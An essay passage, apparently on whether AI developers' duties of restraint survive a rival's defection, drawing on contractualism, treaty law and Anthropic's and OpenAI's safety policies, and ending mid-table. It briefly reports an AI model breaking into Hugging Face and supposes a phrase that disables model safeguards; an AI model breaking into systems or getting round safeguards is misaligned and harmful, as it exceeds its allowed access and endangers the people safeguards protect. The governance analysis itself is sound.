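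Some AI risks may not be tiny. If racing carried the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model, and the catastrophe killed everyone, each stranger's complaint would be 150 times as strong as the engineer's. Alder might reply that AI could also cure the strangers' diseases, much as the second vaccine saves most of the children. That would be a reason to build AI, but Alder has to justify skipping the test, which would delay a cure by only eight weeks.

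Some of the people put at risk expect no benefit at all. The Stanford entry describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and is killed by debris from a passing plane. Contractualists can answer that Jeb benefits from a general freedom to live as one chooses, even if other people's choices impose small risks on him. This answer works for planes, because Jeb also imposes small risks on others when he drives his cart. It is much less convincing for a freedom that only a few companies can use and whose use might kill millions of people.

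### Which restraints does a developer owe to whom?

Alder often owes the same restraint to its rivals and to the people at risk, but for different reasons. If Birch defects, Alder can lose its duty to rivals and still have its duty to the people at risk.

| Restraint | What Alder owes its rivals | What Alder owes people at risk | Effect of Birch's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed pacing or a shared training pause | To keep its word and do its share | Not to build faster than it can make safe | Birch may lose its claim; the other companies and the public keep theirs |
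| Security of model weights | Not to let a thief undo their restraint | Not to let a thief turn the model against them | Alder may need stronger security |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | Little, unless they agreed on common safeguards | Nearly all of it | None by itself |
| Incident disclosure | Technical details, if they have agreed to exchange them | Warnings, and the truth about any harm | Alder may stop the exchange but not the warnings |
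| A promise to the public | Nothing extra | Whatever it promised | None, unless the promise made Birch's conduct a condition |

Agreed pacing depends most on rivals, since Alder and Birch could cancel their agreement whenever they both wanted to. If they owed restraint to nobody else, two companies could make a dangerous race permissible just by agreeing to it. Tosi discusses a man who hires a hitman and then complains that the hitman did not do the job. On one view, the contract gave the man no right to the killing, because the hitman was never free to commit it. On another, the contract created an obligation, but the duty not to murder easily overrides it. On both views, the victim still has a claim not to be killed, whatever the two men agreed.

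A rival's defection can require a developer to do more to secure its model weights. Anthropic recommends that security for the most capable models match the strongest likely attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. If Birch leaves the regime, Alder has to start guarding its weights against Birch.

Developers owe safeguards against weapons misuse mainly to the possible victims, and Anthropic's policy fits this. Anthropic expects to filter dangerous answers, control who may bypass the filters and pay outsiders who find weaknesses "regardless of what any other company does". OpenAI's policy lets it weaken safeguards, even those against biological and chemical weapons, when rivals are careless. This exception is defensible only if OpenAI meets its own condition that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully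 increase the overall risk, because that condition is what protects the victims.

Duties to disclose incidents are split more evenly between rivals and the people put at risk. After its model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI owed that company an account of what had happened, whether or not other developers were reporting their own incidents. Exchanging technical details with competitors is more like a bargain. Suppose Alder discovers a phrase that disables the safeguards on both its model and Birch's, and Birch has stopped sharing such discoveries. Alder no longer owes Birch the favour, but it should still warn Birch because a terrorist could use the phrase on Birch's model.

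Written rules often give the public a weaker claim to hear about problems than morality does. When staff report a breach of Anthropic's policy, and the company confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

### What does a promise to the public add?

Suppose Alder announces on its website that it will not sell any model with dangerous biological capabilities until an outside laboratory has tested it for eight weeks. Alder already had a duty not to endanger people, but that duty does not settle whether six weeks of testing would be enough. The promise sets the minimum at eight, and it gives people grounds for complaint if Alder ends the testing early, even if they cannot prove that the model was dangerous.

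If Alder and Birch make a bargain, Birch can release Alder from it, and Birch's breach may free Alder too, because Birch gave its own promise in exchange. But Birch gave nothing in exchange for the announcement on the website and is just one of its readers.

Alder could also have promised the public that it would wait for as long as Birch did. Birch's early sale would then end Alder's duty under that promise, but only because Alder had written that condition into it. If Alder sold while Birch was still waiting, it would break its promise to the public. Birch could complain of a broken promise only if Alder had made one to Birch as well.

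It is harder to say who could release Alder from a promise to the public. An engineer who took lower pay because of the promise, or a hospital that chose Alder's products because of it, can give up their own claim but no one else's. A legislature might be able to release Alder on behalf of its citizens, but not on behalf of foreigners. Alder cannot release itself, because a promise that its maker can cancel at will is not binding.

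A company can, however, promise less from the start. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for reducing risk. It describes these as public goals against which it will openly grade its progress, "not hard commitments". It also says it will strive not to make a goal easier just because it has failed to reach it. Readers are therefore owed honest grades and an honest effort, but not success. The policy as a whole lets the board make changes, so its clearest promise is that Anthropic will follow the current text and publish any new one. Whether Anthropic broke a promise in February 2026 depends partly on how much more than that people could reasonably have expected.

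### What if the public wants the race?

Suppose 60 per cent of Americans tell pollsters that they want American companies to stay ahead of China at almost any cost. Alder might say that the people to whom it owes restraint have waived it. *The Significance of a Duty's Direction* supports part of this, arguing that the person owed a duty decides, within proper limits, how much its performance matters.

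But the 60 per cent can waive only their own claims, not those of the other 40 per cent or the fisherman abroad. Governments sometimes permit risks on behalf of people who object, as with driving, and a law that permitted the race after open debate would carry more weight than a poll. Such a law still could not waive the claims of people in other countries or people not yet born, and contractualists think we must be able to justify what we do to them too.

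People also need to know what they are accepting and, ideally, to have a way to avoid it. In one of Scanlon's examples, a city removes hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. The Stanford entry adds a curious resident who climbs over the barriers to look. She has little complaint if she falls ill, because the city gave her a fair chance to stay safe. Nobody can give everyone a comparable chance to avoid a pandemic.

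People can also want both to stay ahead and to have safeguards. A voter who fears China may be glad that Alder is training a stronger model and still expect the model to refuse to help terrorists.

### Does a duty to the public depend on rivals anyway?

Another objection is that the people at risk care about surviving, and Birch affects their survival as much as Alder does. If Birch's model is already spreading pathogen instructions, Alder's waiting may no longer protect anyone. Alder's duty to the public would then depend on what Birch does.

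This is partly right, but it makes Birch's conduct matter only through its effect on the danger. Suppose Birch kept its word, but burglars stole its model and published it. The pathogen instructions would spread just as they would if Birch had sold the model. If waiting is pointless for Alder in one case, it is equally pointless in the other, so Birch's broken promise is not what changed Alder's duty.

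Suppose instead that Birch breaks the agreement by selling a model that turns out to be harmless. Birch has wronged Alder, but the public is in no more danger than before, so Alder still owes the public what it owed before. A developer that justifies itself to the public by citing a rival's conduct therefore has to explain how that conduct changed the danger, not just that it broke an agreement.

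### Can people who cannot enforce a duty have a claim to it?

The eight billion people at risk cannot practically waive or enforce Alder's duty of restraint, and most have never heard of Alder. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) lists control, demand and interest as competing explanations of what makes a duty owed to someone in particular. On Hart's version of the control explanation, a legal right is largely a set of powers over someone else's duty, above all the power to sue. If the fisherman has no such power, perhaps Alder owes no duty to him in particular.

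Jonker's examples count against making control essential to being owed a duty, since someone can owe a duty to a dead friend who will never sue. Even if the objection is correct, and Alder's duty resembles the duty not to cut down redwoods, nobody in particular can waive it, and that includes Birch. The objection therefore would not excuse Alder, though it would change who deserves an apology.

It does identify a practical weakness. Birch has lawyers and will notice within hours if Alder breaks their agreement, while the fisherman may never learn that Alder skipped a test. A developer can therefore easily come to act as if it answers only to its competitors. Others can demand on the fisherman's behalf that Alder meet its duty, as Jonker allows, but they need information and some power to act on it. Regulators could have both, and evaluators with the right to publish have at least the information.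 Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures.

Most of these arrangements would have to work before the harm occurs. Jonker's account of directed duties relies on apology, compensation and forgiveness, but a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to receive an apology or compensation, or to forgive.

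## What does international law allow when another party breaks its word?

States have long faced Alder's problem, usually without a court that could order the other side to perform. International law gives them two separate remedies. A state may sometimes end or suspend a treaty that another party has broken. It may also temporarily stop performing one of its own obligations to press the wrongdoer to comply. Both remedies have limits, some of which would make sense for AI developers too.

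### When a breach ends or suspends a treaty

The main rules are in Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. They apply only to a material breach, which means either repudiating a treaty in a way the Convention does not permit or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

A supporting provision can be essential. Suppose several states agree to limit AI training and to let inspectors count their chips. A state that expels the inspectors may commit a material breach even if it has stayed within the training limit, because the other states can't rely on the limit unless the chips are counted. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough. The definition refers only to the importance of the provision, but an influential 1987 American restatement of the law requires a significant violation.

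A material breach does not end a treaty automatically. It entitles other parties to respond, and their options depend on the kind of treaty.

| Kind of treaty | Who may respond | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The other party | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
| Multilateral | All the other parties, if they are unanimous | Terminate or suspend it, either towards the violator or among everyone |
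| Multilateral | A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend it towards the violator |
| Multilateral, where one breach radically changes every party's position | Any party except the violator | Suspend it with respect to itself, and so towards everyone |

If three states, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agreed to cut their tariffs on steel and Birch raises its tariff on Alder's steel, Alder can raise its tariff on Birch's steel while keeping its tariff on Cedar's steel low. Disarmament, the standard example of the last row, Article 60(2)(c), is different. If the three states have given up a type of missile and Birch starts building it, Alder cannot rearm against Birch alone, because its new missiles could also hit Cedar. Alder the company had the same difficulty, because it could not wait with Cedar while racing against Birch.

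Even in the disarmament case, Alder may only suspend the treaty. Alder would need Cedar's agreement to terminate it, though it could terminate a bilateral treaty by itself.

Suspending a treaty only pauses the duty to perform it, so the parties must not obstruct its resumption in the meantime. If an AI agreement required states to keep powerful models secret, publishing a model's weights during a suspension would break this rule, because nobody could recall them.

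The Vienna Convention also regulates how a state may leave a treaty. The state must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If a party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A state can lose its right to invoke a breach if it learns of the breach and carries on as though the treaty were still in force. Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty.

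### The exception for protecting people

Article 60(5) prevents states from using a breach as grounds to suspend or end provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. The Geneva Conventions, for instance, forbid states to kill prisoners of war. If one side kills its prisoners, the other may not kill prisoners in return, since those prisoners did not break the rule.

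A limit on the size of training runs would probably fall outside this exception, which applies more naturally to rules about how a state treats people than to rules about what it builds. The purpose of AI restraint is to keep people alive, but most disarmament treaties have that purpose too, and lawyers still treat disarmament as the main example of a treaty that any party may suspend after a material breach.

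Some other parts of an AI agreement have a stronger claim. A state that had promised not to punish whistleblowers should not be able to imprison them because another state had exceeded its training limit. States could still dispute whether the agreement as a whole was "of a humanitarian character", so its drafters would do better to state in the text that the protection continues after another party's breach. Article 60(4) lets a treaty set its own rules on breach.

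### Countermeasures

Suppose the state of Birch unlawfully seizes ships from another state, Alder, and Alder responds by freezing Birch's government bank accounts, which a separate agreement forbids. Alder may be able to defend the freeze as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may use, within limits, to make the wrongdoing state comply with the law.

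The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the usual statement of these limits. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted these articles, and the General Assembly annexed them to a resolution. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Article 22 includes countermeasures among the circumstances that stop an act from being wrongful, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions for taking them.

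A countermeasure may be used only to get the responsible state to stop its wrongdoing and repair the damage, not to punish it. The injured state may withhold only what it owes the wrongdoer, so if freezing Birch's accounts also broke a promise to Cedar, Alder would still have wronged Cedar. Alder also acts at its own risk, because the freeze was unlawful if Birch turns out to have had a right to seize the ships.

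Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision and offer to negotiate. Under Article 52 of the United Nations articles, the injured state may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving that notice or offering to negotiate. Article 51 requires any countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights were at stake. The injured state should also choose, as far as possible, a measure that lets it resume meeting its own obligations later.

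A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other rules from which no state may depart. The injured state must also respect the other state's diplomats and embassies, and any procedure the two have for settling the dispute. It must end the countermeasure once the wrongdoer has complied, and suspend it if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both states.

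People easily confuse countermeasures with the rules on material breach, since both let one state's wrongdoing affect what another has to do.

| | Response to a material breach | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Repudiation of a treaty, or violation of an essential provision | Any breach of international law that injured the state |
| Which obligations it affects | Those in the broken treaty | Any that the injured state owes the wrongdoer, apart from the untouchable ones |
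| What happens to them | They end, or cease to bind for a time | They still bind, but the state has an excuse for not performing |
| Must it aim at compliance? | No | Yes |

A countermeasure therefore leaves Alder's duty in place but gives Alder a temporary excuse for not fulfilling it. This effect was not among the five ways Birch's breach could change Alder's duty. Alder needs no excuse for unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as ending voluntary aid.

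### What judges have accepted

In the *Air Service Agreement* case (1978), an arbitral tribunal accepted a countermeasure by the United States against France. Pan Am, an American airline, wanted to switch passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. France thought the two countries' aviation agreement did not allow this, and French police stopped the passengers from getting off the plane. The United States prepared to ban Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The governments agreed to go to arbitration just before the ban was to start.

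The tribunal decided that Pan Am was entitled to change planes and that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. It thought that judges can assess proportionality only approximately, and must consider the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. On that basis, it found that the American measures were not clearly disproportionate. It also warned that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party", because they can escalate a dispute.

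In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), the International Court of Justice ruled partly against both sides. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing the danger to the environment, and Czechoslovakia prepared an alternative scheme on its own territory. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty. In October, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its alternative scheme.

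The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had no right to abandon the work. Czechoslovakia could build its alternative but not operate it, because diverting the river deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water they shared and was therefore a disproportionate response to Hungary's breach. Hungary could not use the diversion to justify ending the treaty in May 1992, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river. The Court concluded that the treaty was still in force although both countries had broken it.

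Hobbes would have been more lenient towards someone in Hungary's position. He would have held that Birch's advertising for an early launch was enough to void the agreement, because no court would enforce it. The International Court's reasoning would require Alder to wait for the launch itself, unless Birch had already repudiated the agreement, for example by announcing that it would not finish the test.

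Greece tried a simpler argument in the *Interim Accord* case (2011). In 1995 it had promised what is now North Macedonia not to object if the country applied to join international organisations under a provisional name, but it objected when the country sought to join NATO in 2008. Greece argued that a party need not perform its obligations if the other has not performed, an old plea from contract law called the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*. It also argued that its objection was a countermeasure or a response to a material breach.

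The Court rejected all three defences and found, by 15 votes to 1, that Greece had broken its promise. Greece had proved only one breach by its neighbour, an army regiment's use of a forbidden symbol, which had stopped in 2004. The Court was not persuaded that Greece had objected four years later because of the symbol, or to stop a use that had already ended. Since the old plea failed on the facts, the Court did not decide whether international law recognises it.

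An AI developer could easily make Greece's mistake. If Birch skipped a test two years ago but has tested every model since, Alder cannot convincingly cite that lapse as its reason for skipping a test today.

### How the United States left one treaty and kept the limits of another

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In December 2018, after years of complaints, the United States declared that Russia was in material breach because it had developed a banned cruise missile. It gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations.

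On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing a Russian breach, and Russia said that it would do the same. The suspension released the United States only temporarily. To leave permanently, it used the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required six months' notice. The treaty ended on 2 August, and later that month the United States tested a missile of a kind the treaty had prohibited.

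No court ever decided who had broken the treaty. The United States also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to Russia's compliance, since China had never joined and had many missiles in the prohibited range. Those missiles could not breach the treaty, because a treaty binds only states that have consented to it. When a state has several reasons to leave, it may sincerely accuse another party of breach but leave for a different reason.

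The United States responded differently when Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Russia alleged the United States was not complying. In 2023 the United States called the suspension invalid and took what it described as countermeasures. It stopped giving Russia certain data about its missiles, but kept its weapons within the treaty's limits and offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied.

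These measures did not bring Russia back, and the treaty has since expired. But they show that an injured party can withhold something the violator values without abandoning the restraint, as Alder could by keeping its unpublished research from Birch.

### What kind of treaty would limit AI?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those of more than 10²². It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and keep all but small groups of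 AI chips in monitored facilities.

A multilateral treaty limiting AI training would be similar to a disarmament treaty. If one member secretly trained a much more capable model, it would change the position of every other member, and none of them could respond by training a model that affected only the violator. Under the default rule in Article 60(2)(c), each of them could therefore suspend its own limits. A bilateral treaty between the United States and China would be more fragile, because either could terminate it over the other's material breach. The two countries therefore have a reason to include others from the start, even those with little AI industry.

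But Scher and colleagues want to stop a violation without releasing the other parties from their obligations. Their articles on disputes, enforcement and withdrawal give no party a right to resume forbidden training because another has cheated. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can investigate, demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

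If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any party may take "Protective Actions". These can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The state taking them must publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop when those conditions are met.

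Protective Actions resemble countermeasures in being temporary, proportionate and aimed at compliance. The main difference is that countermeasures may not involve force. The draft instead relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which it claims may require pre-emptive action. This basis is weak because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far states may act before one occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Parties might agree not to retaliate against one another's strikes, but their agreement could not bind a state that never joined.

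Another problem is that the Council decides by consensus, so it may be unable to find against the United States or China, the states most capable of a dangerous breach. Parties could still act without waiting for the Council, but each would then be judging for itself whether another had cheated, which is how the INF Treaty ended.

Whether a treaty should respond to a breach by releasing the other parties or by stopping the violator depends on what the parties fear. A state that matches a rival's missiles may restore deterrence. But if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, matching the violator would only add another way for everyone to die. A government that mainly feared a rival's victory would want the right to match. The treaty text should state which response the parties chose. The draft's articles on breach do not expressly exclude Article 60, so a party could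 argue that it may suspend its limits anyway.

### Leaving without a breach

Most arms control treaties also let a state leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the proposals for AI copy this wording. They differ mainly in what a departing state has to do.

| Proposal | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) | 6 months | The state must say which events endangered its interests |
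| Finke | 4 months | None specified beyond extraordinary events; the agreement itself expires after 5 years unless the parties extend it or agree on how to relax it |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment |

The notice periods serve nearly opposite purposes. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, and members need time to stay ahead. Finke chooses four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice to make sure that the departing state cannot build superintelligence after it leaves. Under their draft, that state would also remain subject to Protective Actions, so leaving the treaty would not free it to race.

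Even without a withdrawal clause, a state might be able to leave a treaty because of an outsider's progress. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that these conditions would likely be met if a non-member had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

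This is doubtful, because Finke's own proposal provides for that event, and negotiators who chose a notice period with it in mind would find it hard to call it unforeseen. Courts also apply the rule strictly. In the Danube case, Hungary cited political upheaval, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge, but the International Court of Justice found that these did not radically transform the obligations. States that want an outsider's progress to release them should therefore write this into the treaty.

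### What companies can borrow

Companies' safety policies are not treaties between states. OpenAI wrote its framework by itself, so a rival that goes without safeguards breaks no promise to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore has no treaty partner's breach to invoke and, unless the rival has violated some other duty to it, no wrong to correct with a countermeasure. The framework's exception for such rivals is more like a condition that a state writes into its own promise.

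An enforceable contract between Alder and Birch would be a closer match, but then Alder could usually take Birch to court. States allow one another countermeasures largely because they often have no court to go to. A company that can sue, complain to a regulator or go to an agreed arbitrator has less need, and so less excuse, to enforce its rights itself.

The procedure for countermeasures does transfer to AI developers. Its conditions exist because a state that takes countermeasures is judging its own case and may benefit from finding the other side guilty. A developer deciding whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards is in the same position. It may be right about the rival, but others have good reason to ask for evidence, notice and a way to reverse the decision.

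### OpenAI's clause compared with a countermeasure

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents its exception as a response to changes in the industry. The exception's four conditions partly overlap with the 2001 Articles.

| Condition on countermeasures | Nearest condition in OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|
| Another state has committed a wrong | OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, which need not be a wrong |
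| The injured state demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate | OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, but need not contact the rival |
| The measure is commensurate with the injury | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's |
| The aim is to make the wrongdoer comply | None |
| The measure affects only what the state owes the wrongdoer | None |
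| The state can resume performance, and must do so once the other complies | None |

OpenAI's clause most closely matches the international law of countermeasures on confirmation and public notice. Like OpenAI, a state first judges the facts for itself. If a court later finds that the state was mistaken, its countermeasure was unlawful, whereas OpenAI's clause sets no consequence for a mistake.

OpenAI's clause is in one way stricter about the size of the response. A state compares its countermeasure with the injury it suffered, whereas OpenAI has to consider how weaker safeguards would affect everyone's risk.

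Most importantly, OpenAI's four conditions don't include the aim of bringing the rival back into compliance. OpenAI could satisfy all four without ever asking the rival to improve, and weakening its own safeguards would put no pressure on the rival to do so. It might even help the rival by making the rival's safeguards look less inadequate by comparison. The American ban on French flights, by contrast, deprived France of something it could recover by changing its conduct.

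The clause's four conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its old standard once the reason for the exception is gone, for example if the rival adopted excellent safeguards a month later. A temporary change could become permanent because nobody had set a date for reviewing it.

OpenAI could fix both omissions and keep the exception. It could promise to write to the rival first, name the safeguards it wants the rival to adopt, and set a deadline for a reply. It could list which of its own requirements it would relax, review the decision every month, and restore the requirements within a set period once the rival had complied. It could also exclude any change it could not reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

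The 2001 Articles would allow OpenAI to respond to a competitor only by withholding something it owed that competitor, such as research it had agreed to share. Even the repaired clause would not be a true countermeasure, because OpenAI would be relaxing a protection for the public instead.

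## Does a rival's defection cancel the duty or change what it requires?

A developer that relaxes a protection for the public because a rival has none needs a better reason than the rival's bad behaviour. It could argue that holding back alone would put the world in more danger, that its own models would add little to the danger its rival has already created, or that careful companies should not have to carry careless companies' share of the burden.

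### When pausing alone makes things worse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues against pausing alone on the grounds that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose Alder is deciding whether to pause alone. Its pause would remove some risk of catastrophe, *a*, but add some risk, *b*, because Alder would lose influence and less careful companies would take the lead. The pause makes the world less safe only if *b* is greater than *a*.

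Suppose that this year Alder's models have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Birch's have a 4 per cent chance, for a total of about 6 per cent. If Alder pauses, it removes its own 2 points of risk. But Birch has been copying some of Alder's safeguards, and it becomes less careful without Alder's example. If Birch's risk rises to 5.5 per cent, *b* is 1.5 and the pause has still made everyone safer. If it rises to 7 per cent, *b* is 3 and Alder should have carried on.

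Nobody can measure *a* or *b* precisely, and *a* is easy to underestimate. It includes both the danger from Alder's own models and any danger Alder adds by speeding up its rivals. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field. If Alder stops, a rival that was copying its methods may slow down, and another may feel less need to hurry. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's description of its strategy as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. But a leading developer partly determines how soon powerful AI comes, so it cannot treat the date as fixed when it estimates *a*.

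For *b* to be large, at least some of the following have to be true:

1. Alder would lose much of its influence over rivals and governments.
2. Alder has to keep training more capable models to do useful safety research.
3. The companies that would lead in its place are less careful.
4. The pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down.

The evidence is mixed on how much a company's influence over its rivals depends on being in the lead. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others towards good practices more strongly, but that a company that isn't leading can still do so to some extent. Mowshowitz agrees that a company can do this from second place, but objects that a safety-minded leader also induces others to race towards superintelligence. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by withholding Mythos until June 2026, yet in September OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on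 evaluators.

The November delay also did not obviously hurt Anthropic's position. According to Tech Trenches, the company's prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, but its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. All these examples involve holding back some work for weeks or months. A company that stopped everything for years would probably lose staff and customers, and therefore some influence.

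Anthropic's claim about safety research looks doubtful for short pauses. In his September essay, quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities. A pause can therefore increase safety research for a while, and Anthropic moved staff to safety work during its November delay. Eventually a company might need stronger models to study problems that weaker ones do not have.

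Whether the next leader would be less careful depends on who it is. If OpenAI took over from Anthropic, *b* might be small, since OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models for safety reasons in 2026. It would be much larger if the new leader did no testing. Developers judge this poorly because each has a motive to think itself more careful than its rivals. Alder and Birch could each refuse to pause for fear of letting the other lead.

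### Would anyone notice?

One disagreement is about whether a lone pause would persuade others. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the policy change he led at Anthropic. He describes a grey zone in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would mostly see a pause in this zone as crying wolf.

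In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They do not expect the same reaction if the company reports that the risk is unacceptably high but releases the model anyway. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post of April 2026, similarly argues that it never made sense to expect a consensus about the danger until Anthropic had made a larger public sacrifice.

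This reply has some force, because people have reason to believe a company that gives up money to make its point. But the November delay offers little support for the reply so far. UA.News reports that hours after Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence rather than a matching delay.

The length of the pause matters a lot. If Alder is three months ahead, it will still be ahead after pausing for six weeks, so *b* is likely to be close to zero. If it pauses for two years, it could lose nearly all its influence. Karnofsky mainly objects to a long pause. He thought Anthropic's old policy might have required it to stop for years, until it could protect its models from attacks by states. He accepts that pausing alone to sound the alarm could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics.

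The argument is even weaker for a company that is far behind. It cannot say that its pause would give the lead to someone less careful, because it does not have the lead.

Lifland wants the United States to pause before it negotiates with China, partly to gain time and partly to show that it is serious. In terms of the inequality, he expects an early pause to sacrifice little while the lead lasts and to make an agreement more likely. He also accepts that a lone pause can last too long, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. But his plan is for a government, which can negotiate with China and restrain every company on its territory. Alder can do neither, so the case for an American pause does not show that Alder should pause alone.

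### What a lone pause does not settle

The comparison of *a* and *b* is about results, not fairness. If *a* is greater than *b*, Alder's pause makes people safer however badly Birch has behaved.

A lone pause can also be harmful when a joint pause would be best. In the example where *b* is 3, Alder's pause raises the total risk from 6 per cent to 7, but a joint pause would remove all 6. A developer that refuses to pause alone on these grounds has a strong reason to seek a joint pause. Williams and Freund say that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, although they recognise that the political environment makes this difficult. The policy Karnofsky helped write blames a collective action problem, but he does not think of the race as a coordination problem, and he considers it implausible that other developers would match a long slowdown.

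METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, set stricter terms. A company could continue in some cases if it believed that others' progress posed an unacceptable risk, but only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Under these terms, a rival's defection changes the duty from pausing to lobbying and disclosing the danger. Karnofsky would now tone down the language about immediate danger, because developers are likely to spend a long time in the grey zone.

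Even if *b* is greater than *a*, Alder is not permitted to drop its safeguards. The argument depends on Alder staying near the frontier, which it can usually do while filtering requests about pathogens.

### Adding little to an existing danger

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The danger from Birch's model is avoidable if Birch would withdraw the model when asked, or if a court could order Birch to, so Alder should not treat that danger as background risk.

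A second dangerous model sometimes adds little risk. If Birch's model gives pathogen instructions to anyone who asks, a terrorist gains hardly anything from having Alder's as well. But other dangers grow with the number of dangerous models, because each one is another target for thieves and another system that its developer might lose control of. Alder would therefore have to show that Birch's model had created the same danger, for the same people, that Alder's own safeguards were preventing.

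Anthropic's 2024 exception for cases where rivals were careless rested on the claim that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". A critic who quotes this clause objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross such thresholds first, when the extra risk might not be small. The critic warns that pointing to worse rivals could become "a basically universal excuse". Williams and Freund see a similar problem in the old clause because it gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They think it is better for a company to drop a commitment openly than to keep one it will not follow.

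In its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the combined risk from all developers' models. This is a partial remedy because it lets readers see the full danger but still allows Anthropic to go ahead.

### How small steps add up

In this example, four companies receive equal numbers of dangerous requests. At Alder, Birch and Cedar, 100 in every 10,000 get past the safeguards. The fourth, Dune, attracts customers by refusing less than its rivals, and lets through 110.

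Alder, Birch and Cedar follow a rule similar to OpenAI's. Each may loosen its safeguards if it stays more protective than the worst rival and adds little to the overall risk. All three move to 109. Dune has almost lost its selling point, so it moves to 120. The others then move to 119, and the process continues.

| Round | Dune | Alder, Birch and Cedar, each | Sum of the four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
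| Start | 110 | 100 | 410 |
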